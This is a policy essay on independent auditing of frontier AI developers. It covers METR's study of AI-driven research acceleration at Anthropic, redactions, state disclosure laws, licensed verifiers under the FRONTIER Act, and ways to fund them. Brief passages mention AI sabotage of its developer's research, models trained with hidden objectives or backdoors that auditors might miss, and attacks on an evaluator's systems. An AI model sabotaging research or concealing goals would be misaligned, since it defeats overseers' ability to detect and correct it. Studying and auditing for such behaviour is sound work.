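That evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount and employees' use of AI. They also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each kind of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

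The audit took eleven weeks, which at that level of effort comes to a little over half a year of one person's work. That would cost about $190,000 at the $350,000 a year that IFP assumed for technical staff at the US center. The median OpenAI researcher's AI use over four months costs more than that at list prices. Even the smallest of the public evaluators could afford several such audits a year if it had the staff and developers gave it access.

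METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can define success and grade the result. The main public evidence is a score that merges many benchmarks into one scale, Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI designed. The estimates differ a good deal with the method:

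| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic may also have progressed slowly just before October 2025, which would exaggerate the later rise. The result for all developers is lower, which Bot Mutiny says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

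AI's share of the acceleration is even harder to estimate. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If the effects simply add up, Anthropic would have progressed at twice its old rate with AI's help and at about 1.2 times its old rate without it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight because a person can set up an experiment in an hour but then wait days for the chips to finish it.

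On the public evidence alone, some acceleration is likely, but a doubling is only one of several reasonable readings. METR's stronger conclusion depends on material that readers cannot see, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include an analysis of what might slow progress, so outsiders cannot check METR's view that it found no such bottleneck.

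METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's remained unsure how to combine them. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but given this uncertainty, a reader with the full data might instead find the case weaker.

METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's word.

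The access also showed that Anthropic's public wording, though accurate about its central estimate, sounded more certain than its private analysis. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making its research much faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just under two and a higher true figure was considered plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic did not say it had met until November.

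METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few participants and badly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. An evaluator that criticises its host in public is probably not just repeating what the host wants to hear, but its criticism does not let anyone else test the result.

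### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, argues that some information could help malicious actors and some, including details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices but kept the right to require redactions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, replied that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, which they cannot do when evidence is hidden.

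Competition is the developers' most persuasive reason for secrecy, and for METR's evidence, secrecy may also serve a public interest. A description of what makes Anthropic's research faster would help rivals, and if they used it, the whole industry would speed up, so people who worry about the pace of AI development also have a reason to want it kept secret. The case for secrecy is weaker for the total compute of a training run. A rival could learn something about Anthropic's efficiency from that figure, but little about how to achieve it.

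A dispute in the British Parliament shows the limits of this argument. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

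The chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that there is a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argues that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asks for a confidential copy by 11 December and writes that Anthropic's reasoning added to his concern that AI companies put competition before public safety.

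Byrne has the stronger argument, because giving the committee a confidential copy would not by itself reveal anything to rivals. Anthropic could answer that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that members of Parliament are not equipped to judge technical evidence. AISI could partly solve both problems. It already handles confidential information about unreleased models, and a few of its specialists could read the report at Anthropic's offices and advise the committee. METR says it works with AISI and gives technical help to the AI Office, but its agreement with Anthropic presumably stops it from passing on what it saw.

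Critics usually give the security argument too little weight. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A small nonprofit or a parliamentary office is easier to break into than a large AI company. This justifies strict rules on where people may read secret material, but not the exclusion of all outsiders, since a visitor who reads a document on the developer's own computer takes no copy away.

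The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a method of attack or a way around a model's safeguards, but a poor reason to withhold the number of chips used in training, which would not help a criminal. OpenAI's appeal to safety in 2023 covered both kinds of information.

Developers do not always state their reasons for withholding information. Reuel and colleagues suggest that several proposed formats for documenting data and models never caught on because companies feared revealing that they had used data unlawfully. A developer with that fear could truthfully call its data commercially sensitive, since disclosure could lead to an expensive lawsuit. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that says this is avoiding a lawsuit or protecting a real trade secret.

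### What California and New York require

Until recently, developers in the United States mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will manage risks as its models improve. Most such measures were voluntary at the time.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some disclosures compulsory for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how involved outside evaluators were. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within one day if lives are in imminent danger.

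The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU AI Act may not. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. These summaries are not public, and the office has to rely on them because it has no right to test the models.

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can ask for it if a published document later proves misleading. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in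 13 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it now permits similar redactions. It requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

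Neither law would have given the public the evidence METR lacked, and neither requires a company to publish its training compute, the number of its chips or the contents of its training data. A developer covered by SB 53 has at least started a run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but the public can't tell from this whether the total was twice or twenty times that. The laws' main contribution is to attach penalties to promises that companies could previously change at will.

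### What outsiders can measure without permission

Once a model is on sale, anyone can pay to test how it behaves. Such tests cover most of what benchmarks measure, and outside researchers do them well, as Reuel and colleagues found for bias and harmful content. Buying access through an ordinary account even has an advantage over an official arrangement with the developer, because the tester gets what other customers get, whereas a developer that knows who is testing could supply a specially prepared version.

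Paid access has limits too. The developer's safety filters stay on, so a refusal may hide an ability that someone who stole the weights could use. Developers can change a model without changing its name, which makes old results hard to repeat, and they can close the account of anyone whose tests look like an attack. Outsiders can also test a model this way only after its release.

Large data centres are difficult to hide. Epoch AI estimates their power capacity from satellite images, building permits and companies' statements, partly by looking at the cooling equipment. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so a site that draws one gigawatt could run about 700,000 of them. At 35% of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in thirty days, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training.

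Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so the type of chip matters as much as the power. Nvidia's sales figures help here, because as a listed company it has to publish its revenue from data-centre chips every quarter. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a rough count of chips sold, though outsiders still have to guess how many each customer received. Google's own chips are harder to count because Google uses many of them itself.

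Like securities filings, data on power and chip sales put an upper limit on how much computing a company can have done, but do not show what the computing was for. A site that could train a Grok 4 every month might be used only to answer customers' questions. If a developer declared a training run to a regulator, though, the regulator could check that the run would fit into the data centres the company was known to use. And if a developer claimed to have stopped training large models while its power use and chip purchases kept growing faster than its number of customers, the regulator would have reason to ask for its records.

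Open-weight models come closest to replacing the access that developers withhold. Researchers can run them without filters, read all their written reasoning, inspect their internal activity and train them further. They can also repeat an old test on the same model. In mid-2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, consistent with the four to seven months AISI found on hacking tasks. By studying open-weight models, an agency can learn roughly what closed models could do a few months earlier and prepare for abilities that will soon be available to anyone.

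Four months is a large gap when progress is fast. At the pace AISI measured for hacking tasks with a large token budget, the best closed models would manage tasks five to eight times as long as the best open ones. At the slower pace it measured with a small budget, they would manage tasks about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long. These figures are rough because Epoch AI measured the four-month gap on different tasks. The gap between open models and those companies use internally is even wider.

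Open-weight models are also imperfect substitutes for closed ones. Findings about how networks work in general often apply to other models, but findings about a particular model's honesty or safeguards may not, because these depend on the developer's post-training. An agency that wants to know whether Claude would sabotage its developer's research cannot find out by testing DeepSeek. Weights do not come with the training data, so outsiders still cannot be sure whether a model has memorised test questions. Researchers cannot count on getting new open-weight models either, because the companies that publish their weights do so by choice and could stop with their next model.

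## Private auditors under public supervision

Outsiders need a developer's permission to check how well it guards its weights or whether it follows its own safety rules. METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside only because Anthropic allowed it. Several proposals would turn such one-off arrangements into a profession, in which private auditors would examine developers and the government would license the auditors and check their work. A public agency with a small budget could then draw on specialists it could not afford to employ.

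### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues set out a detailed version of this idea in January 2026. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because many details about safety and security are rightly confidential and require expertise to interpret. Companies that check their own work have a poor record in other industries. Relying entirely on governments would mean trusting them to have enough expertise and staff, and to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

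The argument about governments applies better to the small US center than to AISI. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the proposal. However, few people outside such organisations have the experience to write one.

Auditors would have access to a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power and the minutes of its decisions, and they could interview staff. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the company as a whole, because a model can do damage before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when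 they change, for example when the company releases a new model.

The four levels of audit differ mainly in how much the auditor must trust the company. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, they can rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for every frontier developer and the second level soon for the leading companies. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice, so the second level goes beyond what anyone had done by January 2026.

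The government would keep a smaller role. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that inspects the accounting firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Public agencies could also refuse to buy AI from companies that have not had an audit.

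### Audits done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no published audit appears to have covered a frontier developer's safety and security as a whole. METR came closest in depth of access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, but it examined only one question. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and the outside inquiry at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in were similarly narrow. AISI tests the abilities and safeguards of particular models before release, but examines little of how the company runs itself.

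Commercial auditors have also begun to certify AI developers. In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Certification shows that a company has procedures for assessing risk and assigns people to follow them, but not that a particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

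### Whether a weak agency can judge strong auditors

An obvious objection to the proposal is that a government unable to test models cannot judge the auditors either. Suppose two firms examine the same model and both write a confident report, but one has missed a hidden backdoor. An official who has only the reports cannot tell which firm did the better work. The government would then be licensing auditors based on their reports alone, and the licences would lead the public to trust them without good reason.

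This is a serious objection, but supervising auditors takes fewer people than auditing. A small technical team can repeat a sample of an auditor's tests. The US center could probably afford to repeat two or three of the expensive hacking suites described earlier, even on its current budget. It could also commission a second audit and compare the results, although two auditors who use the same methods may miss the same fault.

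Another way is to test the auditors on a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model, whereas the others could also study its weights and training data. An agency could give licence applicants the same kind of test. It would need a few good researchers to prepare the model, but it would not need to be better than the applicants at finding the flaw.

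The objection therefore applies to a licensing office staffed only by lawyers and administrators, but not to one with a few dozen specialists. The US center could be such an office if it kept its staff. Private auditors reduce the number of experts a government needs, but a government with no experts would have to trust the auditors as blindly as it now trusts the developers.

### Licensed verifiers in two American bills

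In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would create licensed "independent verification organizations", which this section calls verifiers. A member of the nonprofit Fathom writes in the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the idea came from Fathom and that versions of it are advancing in states from California to Connecticut. In July Obernolte moved the main provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which changes several of them.

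| | Draft Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | The director of the US center | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Developers with such a model, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
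| How often the verifier reports | Every six months | At least every six months |
| Duty on smaller developers | No outside audit | A yearly audit by an unlicensed third party, above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in development spending over three years |
| Public money | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | None listed in the sponsors' summary, apart from a fee for a register of developers |

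Both versions give verifiers a legal right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems. METR had such access only by agreement. The draft would let developers impose reasonable "access limitations". The FRONTIER Act drops that phrase and allows only security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. Verifiers must describe any important limit on their access in the report. They must also cover models that a company uses only internally.

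The FRONTIER Act's higher thresholds limit the verifiers' work to a handful of companies. A developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion of investors' money on a powerful model and sold nothing would not need a licensed verifier or even the yearly audit. Outsiders may not be able to tell which companies qualify, because development spending includes the cost of training but not of serving customers, and Anthropic's accounts combine the two.

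The draft would have turned the US center into something close to a regulator, with ten times its present appropriation. The FRONTIER Act would instead give licensing authority to the new Under Secretary, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no budget for the licensing. If Congress passed the bill without a separate appropriation, the objection above would apply to the official who judges the auditors.

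### What happens after a bad report

Under the draft, as Transformer points out, developers would have to hire a licensed verifier but not follow its recommendations. The FRONTIER Act does not make recommendations automatically binding either, but it adds deadlines. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer must send this judgment to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. Both versions also require the licensing authority to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory, so some recommendations could later become binding.

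The FRONTIER Act provides a stronger remedy for emergencies. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. The penalty for breaking such an order could reach $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for most other breaches is $1 million a day, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing.

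Verifiers would measure developers against a vague standard. A developer passes if, given its precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Customers paid Anthropic about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If revenue is a rough guide to benefit, even a one-in-ten chance of an incident costing $100 billion would pass under a literal reading of the standard, since the expected loss is only $10 billion. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements by regulation, and much of the scheme's value would depend on them.

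The FRONTIER Act also gives verifiers more reason to report faults frankly. Under the draft, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled. The later bill makes an exception if the verifier found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy, but the developer ignored it.

### Progress in Congress

The full draft never became a bill. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models, which most Democrats considered too broad, according to Transformer. Some Republicans objected too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal preemption, the overriding of state law, a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

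Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would override a narrower set of state laws, those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but would still affect California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It would presumably also block a New York State Senate bill that provides for third parties to verify that developers comply with their own safety frameworks.

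After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee session on the bill in September and proposed new language on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on the bipartisan AI proposal and said it might not come until next year (Mark 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Even committee approval would not have meant much by then, since none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

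No committee appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act, so it, like H.R. 9363, will probably lapse in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Three ways to pay

Congress can fund oversight directly, as it does with the US center. This keeps the agency's income out of developers' control, but Congress can still threaten it, and a stopgap budget can freeze it for months. The alternatives are to have developers pay a fee to a public agency or to have each developer pay an auditor of its choice. Both have long records in other industries.

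American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, and industry fees pay for roughly two thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the median time to approve a standard drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

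In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of their data. An AI agency that had to finish its tests within a fixed period would face similar pressure, particularly because the newest models need longer tests.

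The energy company Enron is a well-known example of how company-paid financial audits can fail. In 2000 it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001, after Andersen had approved its misleading accounts for years. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so even a client that provides a small share of an auditor's revenue can have influence. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and requiring independent members of a company's board to choose its auditor.

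These reforms helped but did not solve the problem. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors judged that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because staff had used leaked lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the leaks came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired.

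There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it does not show how much each mattered.

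Neither American bill copies this design, since both let the developer choose and pay its own verifier. The FRONTIER Act bans payments that depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit, and it bars the developer and that auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But a fixed fee can still influence an auditor who wants the same contract next year.

### A levy of 0.1%

A levy on developers' computing could pay for auditors without letting developers choose them. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on computing. The levy would be:

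0.1% × $40 billion = $40 million

That is four times the US center's appropriation. OpenAI, which plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, would add $50 million. Together, the two companies would pay $90 million, slightly more than the $84 million IFP thinks the center needs.

To collect the levy, the government would need to know what each developer spends on computing, including privately held ones that publish no accounts. An auditor could also compare that figure with the developer's own record of its training runs.

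But the income would be unstable. Anthropic's computing cost about $7.4 billion in 2025, so the same levy would have raised only $7.4 million. Income would also rise when chips become more expensive, even if nobody trained a larger model, and fall in a downturn, when developers may be tempted to spend less on safety. An agency whose income grows with the industry may hesitate to slow it down. Congress could reduce these problems by fixing the agency's budget in advance and adjusting the rate each year to raise that amount. The draft Great American AI Act came close to this by allowing the center to charge verifiers and large developers fees up to the cost of its work, and to spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it.

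A levy would also need a clear definition of computing. Google uses its own chips for search, advertising and AI, and would have to divide the cost of the chips among the three. The FRONTIER Act's definition of development spending would be a poor basis because it includes security and evaluation, so a developer that spent more on testing its models would pay a higher levy.

### Few auditors and fewer clients

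Conflicts of interest may be harder to avoid in AI than in accounting. If six developers needed a licensed verifier and three firms had licences, each firm would have two clients on average and could lose half its income by upsetting one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act leaves most such rules to the Under Secretary but has the GAO report every year on the verifiers' independence.

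Waiting periods would make a shortage of experts worse, since most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer. METR needed about two and a half full-time staff to study one question at Anthropic. If each of the four kinds of risk needed a team that size all year, auditing one developer would take ten people, and auditing six would take sixty. At $350,000 each, ten people would cost $3.5 million a year. The money is easy to find, but sixty specialists is more than half the technical staff that AISI took nearly three years to recruit.

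The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that private specialists have more capacity than the government and that competition gives them good incentives. Private firms can offer higher salaries than the federal pay scale allows. But they would recruit some staff from AISI and the US center, which would weaken the bodies that have to supervise them. Competition helps only if customers want a strict auditor. An insurer or a hospital might, but a developer about to release a model may prefer a quick one.

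Auditors normally have another reason to be careful, because investors can sue an accounting firm that approves false accounts. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove this legal pressure. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. This limit has a practical reason, since no small firm could pay for a billion-dollar disaster or easily insure against one, but a cap on damages would have kept some of the pressure.

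### Access without leaks

More auditors mean more places from which someone could steal a model or a trade secret. METR had two near-misses in 2026, and a commercial verifier that worked for several developers would be a more attractive target. It might also reveal one client's methods to another, even unintentionally. To limit these risks, access to the most sensitive material can be limited to a few auditors, who read it at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict copying and note-taking during the yearly compliance audit.

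Brundage and colleagues also propose that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see. This could help with routine records, but the auditor would have to trust the summary. If the developer supplies the model, the auditor would be relying on the developer's own product for evidence about the developer. An open-weight model that the auditor chooses and runs on the developer's premises would be safer, though probably less capable.

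### Checking papers or checking models

Even an independent, expert and secure audit may examine only documents. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company can pass easily by promising little and may fail if its promises are ambitious. To limit this problem, the bill directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks. A licensed verifier must also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough.

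The bill does not explicitly require that verifier to test a model. Applicants for a licence must describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, and the Under Secretary can reject a weak plan or set minimum requirements for assessments. An Under Secretary with technical staff would probably insist on tests, but one without such staff might accept a review of the developer's own results, which is cheaper and easier to compare across companies.

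Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. The point about records is a good one. If a developer waits months to write down why it released a model, its account will be tidier than the actual decision was. Logs of training runs, failed tests and overruled objections are much harder to invent afterwards, particularly if the developer must store them in a form that shows any later change. Keeping these logs costs almost nothing compared with training, and even a small agency could check whether they exist.
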